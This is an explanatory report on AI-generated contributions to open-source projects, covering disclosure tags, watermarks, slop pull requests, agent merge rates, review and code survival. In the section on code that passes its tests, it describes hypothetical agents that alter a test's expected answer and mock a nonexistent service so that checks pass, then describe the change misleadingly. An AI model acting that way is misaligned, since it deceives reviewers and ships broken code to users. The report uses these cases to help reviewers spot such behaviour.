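Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers from ChatGPT in December 2022, a few days after the chatbot launched. Volunteer moderators enforced the ban by deleting answers and suspending accounts. At the end of May 2023, the company that runs the site told them to stop in almost all cases. It argued that detectors were unreliable and that moderators were suspending innocent people.

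Many moderators went on strike in June. They said they did not depend on detectors alone and could often recognize AI answers from other signs, such as an account suddenly posting long, polished answers on many subjects very quickly. The strike ended in August after the two sides negotiated a policy that let moderators act on certain agreed signs.

The company had a point about the detectors of 2023, which were much worse than today's. But better detectors would not have solved the moderators' practical problem. They could delete a wrong answer only after somebody had worked out that it was wrong, and they had used suspected AI authorship as a quick substitute for that work.

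### What people and tools can record

A project can ask for a record instead of guessing whether AI wrote a contribution. Several kinds of record exist, most of them designed for purposes other than identifying AI.

| Record | What it proves | Who must cooperate | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure form or commit tag | The contributor made this statement | The contributor | She omits it, a maintainer deletes it, or someone copies the code without it |
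| Agent session log | Which prompts the agent received and what it did, if nobody altered the log | The contributor, the toolmaker and the project | Someone copies the code elsewhere and leaves the log behind |
| Signed build record | A particular service built this package from this version of the source | The maintainer, the build service and the registry | Someone copies the code into another package |
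| Software bill of materials | The publisher listed these components | The publisher and its suppliers | Pasted code never appears as a component |
| Watermark | A model using a particular key very probably produced the text | The model's developer and whoever holds the key | Someone paraphrases, translates or heavily edits the text |
| C2PA credential | The signer vouched for this file's history, and the file has not changed since | The maker of the camera or software, and the sites that pass the file on | A screenshot or a program that strips the file's hidden data |

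Session logs come closest to showing how a change was made. One tool, the Entire CLI, stores the log of each agent session in the repository and links it to the resulting commit. Baltes and colleagues want toolmakers to attach such logs to pull requests automatically, so that reviewers can look up changes that puzzle them. In the calendar library, a log might show that the agent ran the tests for February 2000 and that they failed at first. This would be evidence of how the code was checked as well as who wrote it. But code pasted from a chatbot in a browser has no log, and Baltes and colleagues concede that nobody can verify that a contributor has disclosed everything. Someone also has to read the logs, which can run to thousands of lines.

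Signed build records and bills of materials cover what happens after the code is written. npm and PyPI both accept signed statements that link a package to its source code, so a developer can tell whether someone substituted a different file on the way to the registry. If the source contains an unchecked AI-written error, the package will contain it too, and its record will still be valid. A bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. It would help the calendar library's users find out that they depend on it, but it wouldn't show who wrote the library's leap-year rule.

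A watermark is a statistical pattern that the AI developer puts into the text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a scheme in which, before picking each token, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" part. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If the two parts are equal, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance.

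If an editor then rewrites the second half in her own words, the first 100 tokens still contain about 70 green ones but the new ones contain only about 50, so the total falls to 120. That is less than three standard deviations above average, and anyone who checks millions of unwatermarked texts will find thousands that score as high. Code can carry less of a watermark even before anyone edits it, because the grammar often allows only one next token. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer can also switch the watermark off.

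C2PA, a standard that media and technology companies developed, attaches a signed history to a file. It is mainly useful for images, video and sound, so it could help with a photograph in a Wikipedia article but does little for text that an editor types or pastes into the edit window.

### The Linux kernel's tag

The best-documented argument over disclosing AI use is among developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They already end each commit message with tags that say who wrote, tested or reviewed the change. LWN, a news site about Linux, reported that in 2025 one developer proposed a new "Generated-by" tag for code that came from a tool. Another, Sasha Levin, wanted to list the AI as a co-developer. The eventual policy uses an "Assisted-by" tag, followed by the name of the tool and the version of the model. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel* (It's FOSS,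 2026) says the policy shipped with Linux 7.0.

Contributors take legal responsibility for a contribution through a separate tag, "Signed-off-by". The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this tag, because only a person can certify that a contribution meets the project's licensing terms. The person who signs must review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it.

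LWN found the new tag on only 31 commits in Linux 7.0 and thought that many contributors were leaving it out. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, reported that by July 2026 it was on 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He still described the rule as widely ignored and wanted the project to either enforce it or drop it.

That month the developers argued about what the tag was for. Corbet recalled that naming the model would let the project find the affected commits if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if the model turned out to produce a certain type of security flaw. He declined to guess whether either use would ever arise. Without the tag, the exact model would be hard to identify later, since the models that Desai and colleagues tested could often identify the company behind a piece of AI prose but almost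 never the exact version of a recent model.

Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement because people followed it unevenly, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody had said what the data was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that he was already using it. He explained, in an exchange that Boris Burkov (2026) continued, that he didn't care about statistics and wanted to know how to review the patch in front of him.

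Burkov asked how much help counts as assistance. His examples range from letting a model write the whole patch to learning something from the AI summary above Google search results. He tags a patch if a model wrote the code, even if he has checked every line, but not if the model only found the bug or reviewed code he wrote. If those uses counted too, he argued, nearly every patch would need the tag and it would stop meaning anything. Honest contributors could draw the line in different places, so the tags would not give a reliable count of AI-assisted patches even if everyone complied.

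Later in July Corbet circulated a patch that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", dropping the model's name. He said at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. By September the kernel's guidance was to use the short form, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

### Do people disclose?

Disclosure was very rare until recently. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) searched a sample of more than 250,000 repositories and found explicit mentions of AI use in only 156. In the widely used packages that Nesbitt examined, the share of commits with some explicit marker of AI rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Commits by agents under their own names stayed at about 0.4% at either end of the year, so nearly all the growth came from people's commits that credited an AI tool.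 (Nesbitt had to check what the tags said, since one of the assistants credited was Daniel Stenberg, the human maintainer of curl.)

Developers becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI explains only part of this increase. Much of the jump in February and March came from Claude Code, a coding agent that by default adds a line crediting itself as co-author. The number of commits with that line rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while the number with Copilot's equivalent rose from one to two. Developers who keep Claude Code's default disclose without deciding to, while those who use another tool may have to add the line themselves.

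Kraishan (2025), *The AI Attribution Paradox*, examined 14,300 commits found by searching for the names of AI tools. Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% explicitly credited it, compared with only 9% for Copilot. Defaults probably also explain part of this difference. Because the search found only commits that name a tool, the figures can't show how many people use AI without mentioning it.

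Projects increasingly ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) found in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* that 137 of 281 AI policies in popular projects (48.8%) require disclosure. Another 46.6% give no guidance on it, and the rest say it is not required. FreeCAD, a design program, asks contributors to disclose AI use in both the pull request and the commit message, while the Python project appreciates disclosure but does not require it.

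Contributors seem more likely to disclose AI use when a project asks about it. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026), as summarized by Rahman and colleagues, found more disclosure and richer review discussion in projects with an explicit AI policy. The policy may not be the cause, since a project may well adopt one because it already receives many AI contributions, which would raise disclosure anyway. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small sample. All eight of the mainstream scientific projects it examined ask about AI in their pull request forms, and in the median project 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use. Only three of the 11 quantum computing projects ask, and their median was 0.43%.

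Contributors disclose AI use in about one pull request in 20, even where every project asks about it. So many developers use AI tools that it is hard to believe the other 19 were all written without them, but the records can't show how many people used AI without disclosing it.

### Are labels worth having?

Labels are useful later if a project wants to audit the commits that came from a faulty model, or if people training new models want to leave out AI-written material. A label also puts the contributor's statement on record, so a maintainer who discovers a lie has a reason to trust that contributor less. Labels are immediately useful to Kroah-Hartman and others, who can use them to decide how to read a patch and how soon.

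Missing labels make all of these uses less reliable. Suppose AI helped with 40 of every 100 patches, but contributors labelled only five of them. An audit of the labelled patches would miss the other 35, which are more than a third of the 95 unlabelled patches. A reviewer who checks unlabelled patches less carefully would also give those 35 less scrutiny.

The kernel developer Vlastimil Babka thinks the rule makes this worse. In a thread that Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) joined, he pointed out that contributors can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise. The extra suspicion therefore falls on those who admit it, and he expects them to stop admitting it. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, replied that hiding AI use is also risky, because maintainers who catch someone doing it will be harder on that person's later work. That risk deters people who plan to keep contributing, but few of those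 who only want one merged pull request for their CV.

It is unclear how much contributors are penalised for disclosing that they used AI. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 64.9% of reviewers said they start with less trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones, and 61.1% said they want more evidence. Kraishan found that commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions, though the tone of the comments stayed neutral. But Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers code changes labelled as human or AI. The label had no statistically detectable effect on which changes the developers accepted. Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they say they are, or the penalty may consist of delays and extra questions, which an experiment about accepting a single change would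 not measure.

Even if everyone complied, a maintainer could not tell from a label whether anyone had checked the code. "Assisted-by: LLM" looks the same on a patch whose author tested every case and on one whose author never opened the file. Debian, another large open-source project, voted in August 2026 to make disclosure optional and quality mandatory, according to TNW. Baltes and colleagues would still ask contributors which tools they used, but they would also ask everyone, whether or not they declare any AI use, which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the change. An honest contributor would then save no work by leaving AI use undisclosed.

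A label can also include some of that information. In a reply to Corbet's patch, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that he had taught his agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". With this label on the leap-year fix, the maintainer would know that the same model had written both the code and the tests, and that she should try February 2000 herself.

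## How much AI-written code reaches open-source projects, and how much is accepted?

Many contributors don't say when they have used AI, and detectors miss a lot of AI-written code, so researchers can't simply count AI-written pull requests. Instead, some count pull requests that maintainers have labelled as slop, some look for a change in the total number, and some count only those openly submitted by coding agents. Others ask maintainers for an estimate. The results range from a few hundred pull requests a month across 10,000 projects to a quarter of everything submitted.

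### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, relied on maintainers' own judgments of which pull requests were AI slop. They searched 10,000 of the most popular and mature projects on GitHub for pull requests with a term such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label. (Some maintainers rename a pull request they consider slop.) One of the researchers checked all 1,959 matches and removed 173 false ones, including some from projects where "slop" meant something else, leaving 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects.

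Until late summer 2025, maintainers labelled no more than five pull requests "slop" in any month. The count was 50 in October, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then levelled off at 327 in June and 335 in July, the last month in the data. Some of the rise may come from wider use of the word, since a maintainer who closed a bad pull request without comment in 2024 might have labelled the same one "slop" in 2026.

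The typical flagged pull request changed two files and added 33 lines, although a few very large ones raise the average to more than 1,400 added lines. Two-thirds were linked to an issue (a bug report or request on the project's page). Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9% of cases, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. They protested in 4.1% of cases.

Projects merged 11 of these pull requests and closed 97.9% without merging, half of those within about six and a half hours. For comparison, Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which projects merged about 85%.

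Pull requests labelled as slop have a very low merge rate almost by definition, because a maintainer seldom puts that label on something she intends to merge. Their low merge rate therefore doesn't show that projects reject nearly all AI-written code. Suppose the calendar library receives 40 AI-written pull requests, merges 28 and closes 12, and the maintainer labels six of those 12 as slop. A search for the label would find only those six, none of them merged, even though the project accepted 70% of the AI-written pull requests.

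The reasons that maintainers gave are more informative, though they often gave none. The paper's abstract says that most of the pull requests were closed or marked without a reason, but its own table puts the number at 439, or about a quarter. Among the reasons that maintainers did give, these were some of the most common:

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| It broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
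| The changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated, with no further explanation | 117 |
| The change had no value for the project | 92 |
| It broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| The contributor's profile looked suspicious | 82 |
| It duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| It lacked evidence of testing | 67 |
| The fix did not solve the problem | 64 |
| The code failed to build | 42 |

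Few of these reasons mean that maintainers found the code to be wrong. They said so fairly directly when a fix failed or the code did not build, but "looks AI-generated" is a guess about who wrote the code, and a missing test is a complaint about how it was checked. A duplicate may be good code that was submitted after an equivalent change.

Two projects supplied about 42% of the cases. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 projects had four or fewer. Transformers and Click also skew the breakdown of reasons, because they account for 339 of the 439 pull requests without an explanation. Excluding both projects hardly changes the share of pull requests closed without merging, which becomes 96.5%.

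The count of 1,786 is a lower bound on how many pull requests maintainers regarded as slop. The search could not find those that maintainers closed without a label, described in other words or deleted, and seven pull requests disappeared between the search and the researchers' closer reading. The other 9,924 projects may also have received slop. A few of the flagged pull requests, however, may have come from inexperienced people who used no AI.

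### Did projects receive more pull requests in 2025?

If AI brings in many extra contributions, the total should rise whether or not anyone labels them as AI-written. Afroz and colleagues looked for such a rise in about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues from 2023 to 2025. These came from 294 widely used projects, each with at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). They excluded accounts whose names marked them as bots, which would leave out an agent such as Devin that works under its own bot account. Their figures therefore mostly describe what people submitted, with or without AI.

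The researchers estimated what would have happened in 2025 without the surge in AI use, to judge whether the year was unusual. They used a Bayesian structural time series, a statistical model that estimates a number's usual weekly level, and how much it varies, from an earlier period and projects it forward. If the calendar library received about 15 pull requests a week in 2023 and 2024, the model might project 15 a week for 2025, with a margin of error. If 16 a week actually arrived, the estimated effect would be one extra pull request a week, or 6.7%.

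The 294 projects received 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than projected. That is about 520 extra a week, or 27,000 over the year, but fewer than two a week per project on average. The merge rate was 1.06% lower than projected, a difference of only about one percentage point.

The merge rate fell much further for one-time contributors, people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project. Theirs was 18.18% below the projection, or about nine percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 50% to roughly 40%. This fits the complaints about strangers who send something careless and vanish. But one-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. Nearly all the growth came from people who had contributed more than once, and their merge rate fell by 3.45%. (Somebody who sends two careless pull requests and then vanishes counts as a repeat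 contributor.)

These estimates are not fully consistent. If the merge rate fell by about three percentage points for repeat contributors and nine for one-time contributors, and the mix of the two hardly changed, the overall rate should have fallen by at least three points instead of one. The model projects each group separately, so the results need not be consistent with each other. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its exact size.

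The study also has no control group of similar projects unaffected by AI, and by 2025 there were probably none left. The 6.8% therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed that year, such as growth in the number of GitHub users or a company hiring more developers for its own project.

As a partial check, Afroz and colleagues ran placebo tests that treated January 2024 as the start of the surge. A sound method should show little or no effect at a made-up date. They found no significant effect for pull requests, which is some reassurance that the 2025 result is not just ordinary growth. They did find significant effects for issues, so the number of issues had begun to depart from its earlier pattern before the supposed cause.

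That matters because the researchers had predicted a rise in issues in 2025, but the number was 8.12% below the projection, or about 431 fewer a week. They suggest that AI tools for finding and reporting bugs arrived later than tools for writing code, and point to a sharp rebound in issues near the end of the year. They may be right, but because the placebo tests failed, the shortfall is poor evidence about AI's effect in either direction.

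### What happens to pull requests from coding agents?

Coding agents that identify themselves are easier to track. AIDev, the dataset behind *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, contains about 932,000 of their pull requests. Researchers find these pull requests by traces such as an agent's account name or a branch (a separate line of work in the code) whose name starts with "codex/", so they miss those from people who use the same tools without leaving a trace.

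*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* uses only the 33,707 pull requests that went to projects with more than 100 stars. These make up less than 4% of the full dataset, so the great majority of what agents openly submit goes to projects that few people follow.

The 28.3% that projects merged instantly apparently took less than a minute each. Nobody can review much code in a minute, so either somebody checked the change before opening the pull request or nobody checked it. Nearly all the instant merges came from OpenAI's Codex. Projects merged 42.9% of its pull requests that quickly, compared with 2.9% for Claude, 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub's Copilot. Merging that fast also requires someone with merge permission to be waiting, or a program that merges automatically. Many of the instant merges therefore probably came from maintainers using an agent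 on their own projects, so they are weak evidence of how projects treat strangers.

Projects accepted 68.7% of the remaining pull requests, bringing the overall acceptance rate to about 78%. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found almost the same rate in an overlapping sample of 489 Python projects, which had merged 77% of 9,428 closed pull requests from five agents up to November 2025. The rate for human pull requests was about 85%, although "human" means only that the researchers saw no sign of a bot or an agent.

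The averages hide large differences between agents. For each agent, the table covers projects that received at least two of its pull requests. The middle column gives each agent's simple merge rate, and the last column gives an estimate adjusted for the projects it was used in.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged | Adjusted merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5,954 | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 191 | 79.1% | 84.3% |
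| Copilot | 1,218 | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 521 | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 1,346 | 37.7% | 43.0% |

Codex drops from first place to second after the adjustment. This can happen to an agent that is used heavily in a few projects that accept nearly all of its work. Suppose one project merges all 900 pull requests it gets from an agent, while ten other projects merge five out of ten each. The agent's simple merge rate is 95%, but a typical project accepts only half of its work. The adjustment brings the estimate closer to the typical project's rate.

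The adjusted figures are still a poor guide to which agent writes the best code. Claude's lead over Codex is not statistically significant and is based on 191 pull requests. People may also give different agents different kinds of work, and the models behind all five have changed since 2025. Acceptance did not clearly improve as projects gained experience with an agent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and estimated merge rates between 63.7% and 68.2%, with no significant differences.

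Acceptance also seems to depend on the kind of task. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a language model to summarize each pull request, then grouped the summaries by topic. People mostly used agents for repetitive, well-structured work. Projects generally merged narrow, clearly defined changes more often than changes that required a broad understanding of the code, though the gap shrank in the last quarter.

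Three Codex pull requests to a project called Kiln had different outcomes. One made a narrow change to the test settings, passed all 14 automated checks and was merged within about a day, with no recorded discussion. Another made a broad change and took about two weeks and several revisions. The developer closed the third unfinished after about five weeks, saying Codex had done "a decent job" but the user interface in particular had needed a lot of fixing.

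In the larger sample, instantly merged pull requests were also smaller, typically changing 68 lines compared with 104 for other agent pull requests. They were less likely to touch critical configuration files (7.1% against 18.4%). Agents sometimes abandon a pull request after a reviewer responds, but *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* found this in only 3.8% of 2,364 cases with human feedback.

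The acceptance rates of nearly 80% for agents' pull requests and below 1% for those flagged as slop can both be correct because they come from different kinds of samples. The agent samples include maintainers' own work and routine changes that someone wanted, while the flagged sample consists of pull requests that annoyed a maintainer enough to label them. Neither rate shows how likely an AI-written pull request from a stranger is to be worth merging. Both rates also measure only whether projects accepted the code, not how well it held up afterwards.

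### What do maintainers and GitHub report?

The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Among the maintainers, 59% reported more contributions since generative AI became popular, and the share was 69% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality and AI-generated, or 31% in the larger projects.

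*Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) points out that the 25% is an estimate from 111 respondents, not a count. The survey's web page nevertheless presents it as a finding that one in four pull requests is slop. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the survey. Maintainers with a slop problem may have been more likely to answer, and people tend to remember the pull requests that irritated them.

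The definition of AI slop can also change when an estimate is reported second-hand. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes the estimate for large projects as covering changes that are "low quality or AI-generated". That would include a careful AI-assisted fix and a careless human one, neither of which is AI slop. The same article reports that six in ten contributors say they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. Contributors and maintainers could both be right if the careless minority sends far more pull requests per person. The six-in-ten figure may also be too high, because careful contributors are probably more willing to answer a survey about how they check their code.

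The maintainers' estimate that 25% of pull requests are slop implies far more slop than has been flagged. The 294 projects that Afroz and colleagues studied received about 8,000 pull requests a week in 2025. If a quarter were slop, they would have received roughly 2,000 slop pull requests a week. Raskin and colleagues found 335 pull requests flagged as slop in all of July 2026, across 10,000 projects. The dates and samples differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. Either maintainers leave most slop unlabelled or the 25% estimate is much too high for projects like these, and both are probably true to some extent.

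Afroz and colleagues cite GitHub's Octoverse report for 2025 as showing growth in both developers and merged pull requests across the whole site. According to the report's title, a new developer joins every second, which would be more than 31 million a year. These totals are hard to interpret as evidence about AI-written code because they combine students' exercises and personal experiments with libraries that millions of people use, and more developers would send more pull requests even without AI. A count of merged pull requests also leaves out those that maintainers had to read and reject.

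### Why can modest averages and dramatic accounts both be true?

The average increase in pull requests can be small even when a few projects receive many more. Suppose 100 projects each receive 20 pull requests a week, and the total then rises by 6.8%, from 2,000 to 2,136. The average increase is fewer than two a week per project. But if all the extra pull requests go to two projects, each of those now receives 88 a week, more than four times as many as before. Their maintainers would be overwhelmed, while the other 98 projects would see no change.

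Real projects show a similar imbalance. Kibana, a program for displaying data and one of the 294 projects, received an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That average had grown by 20% the year before, and another 20% would have taken it to about 437. The remaining 108 a week equal about a fifth of the extra pull requests that Afroz and colleagues estimated for all 294 projects together, which shows how much one busy project can contribute to the total. The increase doesn't show that AI wrote them, since Kibana belongs to a company, Elastic, whose own developers may have submitted more.

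Pull requests that maintainers label as slop are even more concentrated. Transformers had about 100 times as many as the typical affected project, and they came from 298 people. Across all 76 projects, Raskin and colleagues counted 1,074 people who had opened pull requests labelled as slop. Most had opened only one, so banning a few repeat offenders would not have stopped most of these people. Some of the concentration may reflect labelling habits, because a project that labels slop diligently will appear to have more of it.

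Popular projects are also where a merged pull request looks best on a CV, and they tend to have many open issues for an agent to work on. They don't always have enough reviewers to keep up with the extra contributors. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 64% of maintainers of large projects in the survey said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer, and that burnout had overtaken code quality as their main concern. Andrew Lamb's long-standing contributors at Apache DataFusion could therefore wait weeks for a review in a year when the average project saw little change.

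Some of the most striking figures are for bug reports, which studies of pull requests don't count. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and says that some now get hundreds at once. At two to eight hours per report, the range he gives, 100 reports would take one person five weeks to five months of full-time work.

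The studies also cover different periods. Afroz and colleagues' data end in December 2025 and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data end in November 2025, while more than 90% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found date from 2026. A maintainer who complained in May 2026 was describing a period that the first two studies don't cover, so the 6.8% rise may be a poor guide to what projects were receiving by then.

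## What happens to a codebase after AI-written code is merged?

A rejected pull request takes some of a maintainer's time, but merged code stays in the project, where other people build on it and somebody may have to repair it. Projects merged nearly 80% of agents' pull requests in the samples above, so it matters how carefully anyone checked them and what happened to the code afterwards.

### How much review do agents' pull requests get?

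Agent pull requests often show no sign of review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them, merged or not, in projects with at least 100 stars, and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually examined 364 merged agent pull requests. Of these, 79.1% had no visible round of feedback and no commits added by a reviewer. People had visibly stepped in on 56, all but two of which came from Copilot or Devin.

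*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79% of agent pull requests in one dataset and 49% in another were merged without any outside comment or review.

People's pull requests often go unreviewed too. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found no review on 28.9% of agents' pull requests and 34.5% of people's. Many of the reviews came from AI reviewers, and about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's had at least one human reviewer. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's.

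*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* reports a conflicting result. After adjusting for the size of the change, its tests and the project's popularity, it finds 64% lower odds of human review for agents' changes than for people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a similar conflict within its own data, which supported opposite conclusions under different reasonable methods.

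*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes a study by Khelifi and colleagues that compared closed pull requests from agents and people. In every group, at least half of the pull requests had no inline review comments (remarks attached to a particular line).

### Does a missing comment mean that nobody read the code?

A reviewer can check a change thoroughly without commenting, leaving her approval as the only record. She might download the calendar fix, run it for February 1900 and February 2000, find nothing wrong and merge it. In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 55.2% of respondents said that working through the critical cases themselves could be sufficient evidence for approving AI-written code, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Respondents also gave running the code and inspecting its tests a higher priority when AI had written it.

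As with the merges that took less than a minute, developers may have checked the code before the pull request was opened. Farrag notes that many agent pull requests come from the account of a frequent contributor to the project, who has little reason to write comments to herself.

A review comment doesn't prove that anyone read the code. Duma and colleagues count "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. Many reviews may also be shallow. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describe skimming when they have too much to review, and being less careful when code looks polished. The researchers present these accounts as a theory for others to test, so the accounts don't show how often this happens.

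### How can code pass its tests and still be wrong?

Suppose the calendar library already has a correct test, which expects February 2000 to have 29 days. An agent's fix for 1900 again leaves out the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years, so the test fails. The agent then changes the expected answer from 29 to 28 and describes this as updating an outdated test. Every check now passes, so a reviewer who looks only at the results will miss the problem, which is visible in the changes to the test.

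In another hypothetical case, someone asks the agent to add public holidays, and it writes code to fetch them from a web service that doesn't exist. Programmers often test such code with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer, because real services can be slow or unavailable. The agent writes a mock of the nonexistent service that returns 25 December as Christmas Day, and the test passes. The feature fails the first time a user tries it. The test results give no sign of the problem, and using a mock is normal practice, so the reviewer has to look up the service to find out that it doesn't exist.

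### Does agent code repeat what a project already has?

Correct code can still make a project harder to maintain. If an agent writes a second leap-year function because it didn't find the first, both may work today, but a maintainer who later changes one may not know that the other exists.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of repetition in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. It used a model that represents each function as a list of numbers, so that functions doing similar things get similar lists even if their wording differs. Each pull request's score was the closest match between a function it added and one already in the project, out of a maximum of 1. The average was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's.

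The relative difference is large, but it comes from a single project. A pull request that adds more functions also has more chances to produce a close match, so the score may partly reflect how much new code agents write.

Simpler measures showed little difference between agents' and people's code across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Only 11 of about 22,300 file changes scored as high-risk on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code. Agents made five of those changes and people made six. Reviewers' comments were slightly less negative about agents' work. Huang and colleagues think reviewers overlook the repetition because the code looks plausible, but they measured tone across many projects and repetition in only one, so they can't show that the same reviewers missed it.

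Reviewers sometimes point out existing code. Farrag analysed 92,042 inline comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something elsewhere in the project. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references.

Complexity may build up too slowly to show in a single pull request. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, summarize a study by He and colleagues of 807 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up temporarily, but complexity and warnings from static analysis (checking code for suspicious patterns without running it) rose and remained higher.

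*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced warnings introduced by AI-written commits to the latest version of each project, and 22.7% were still there, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026). That figure covers only AI-written code, so it doesn't show whether warnings in human-written code last any longer. A warning can also disappear because somebody deleted the code, even if nobody noticed the problem.

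### How long does agent code survive?

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether people soon rewrite or remove code written by AI agents. It tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects, following each line until someone changed or deleted it or until the end of 2025. With every pull request given equal weight, 34.5% of human-written lines had been changed or deleted by the end, compared with 38.0% of lines from Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous engineer, and 24.1% of lines from four tools that developers supervise more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

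Within the same projects, lines from the supervised tools changed at about three-quarters of the rate of human-written lines (a hazard ratio of 0.76, where 1 would mean equal rates). Devin's ratio of 0.95 was not significantly different from 1. But when every line counted equally, neither group's rate differed significantly from the human rate.

Weighting matters because a few pull requests are very large. Suppose an agent sends ten pull requests to the calendar library. Nine add 20 lines each, which nobody changes, and the tenth adds 820 lines, which somebody rewrites a week later. People have rewritten 82% of the agent's lines but only 10% of its pull requests.

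Other studies reach different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that, over periods of three days to three weeks, people's commits kept all their added lines slightly more often than any agent's. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed their data in 88 ways for *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) to find out why results conflict. Code from the supervised tools, mostly Copilot, almost always lasted about as long as human code or longer.

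For Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that its code changed sooner than people's. But one commit can change a thousand lines at once, so those lines are not independent evidence. After the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

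How long code survives is a poor measure of its quality. People change good code to add features, and bad code can last for years because nobody uses it or because people are afraid to change it. A wrong leap-year rule for February 2000 might survive for a long time in a library whose users mostly look up next week's dates.

### Does it need more fixes?

Xia and Miller separated repairs from other changes. They followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, comparing agents' code with people's code in the same project, and scanned each commit for security problems. The first two rows of the table compare how quickly lines changed, and the rest compare the number of security problems found in the same amount of changed code. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

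| Outcome | Agent rate divided by human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any later change to a line | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Change made by a bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security warnings in the code | 1.14 | 1.08–1.21 |
| Severe security warnings | 1.51 | 1.33–1.70 |
| Known vulnerabilities in dependencies | 1.10 | 1.06–1.15 |
| Severe vulnerabilities in dependencies | 1.15 | 1.08–1.23 |

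Agent-written lines were not clearly more likely to change than human-written ones, but they were more likely to be changed by a bug fix. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. The security findings come from automated scanners, which raise false alarms, so the findings are not a count of confirmed flaws.

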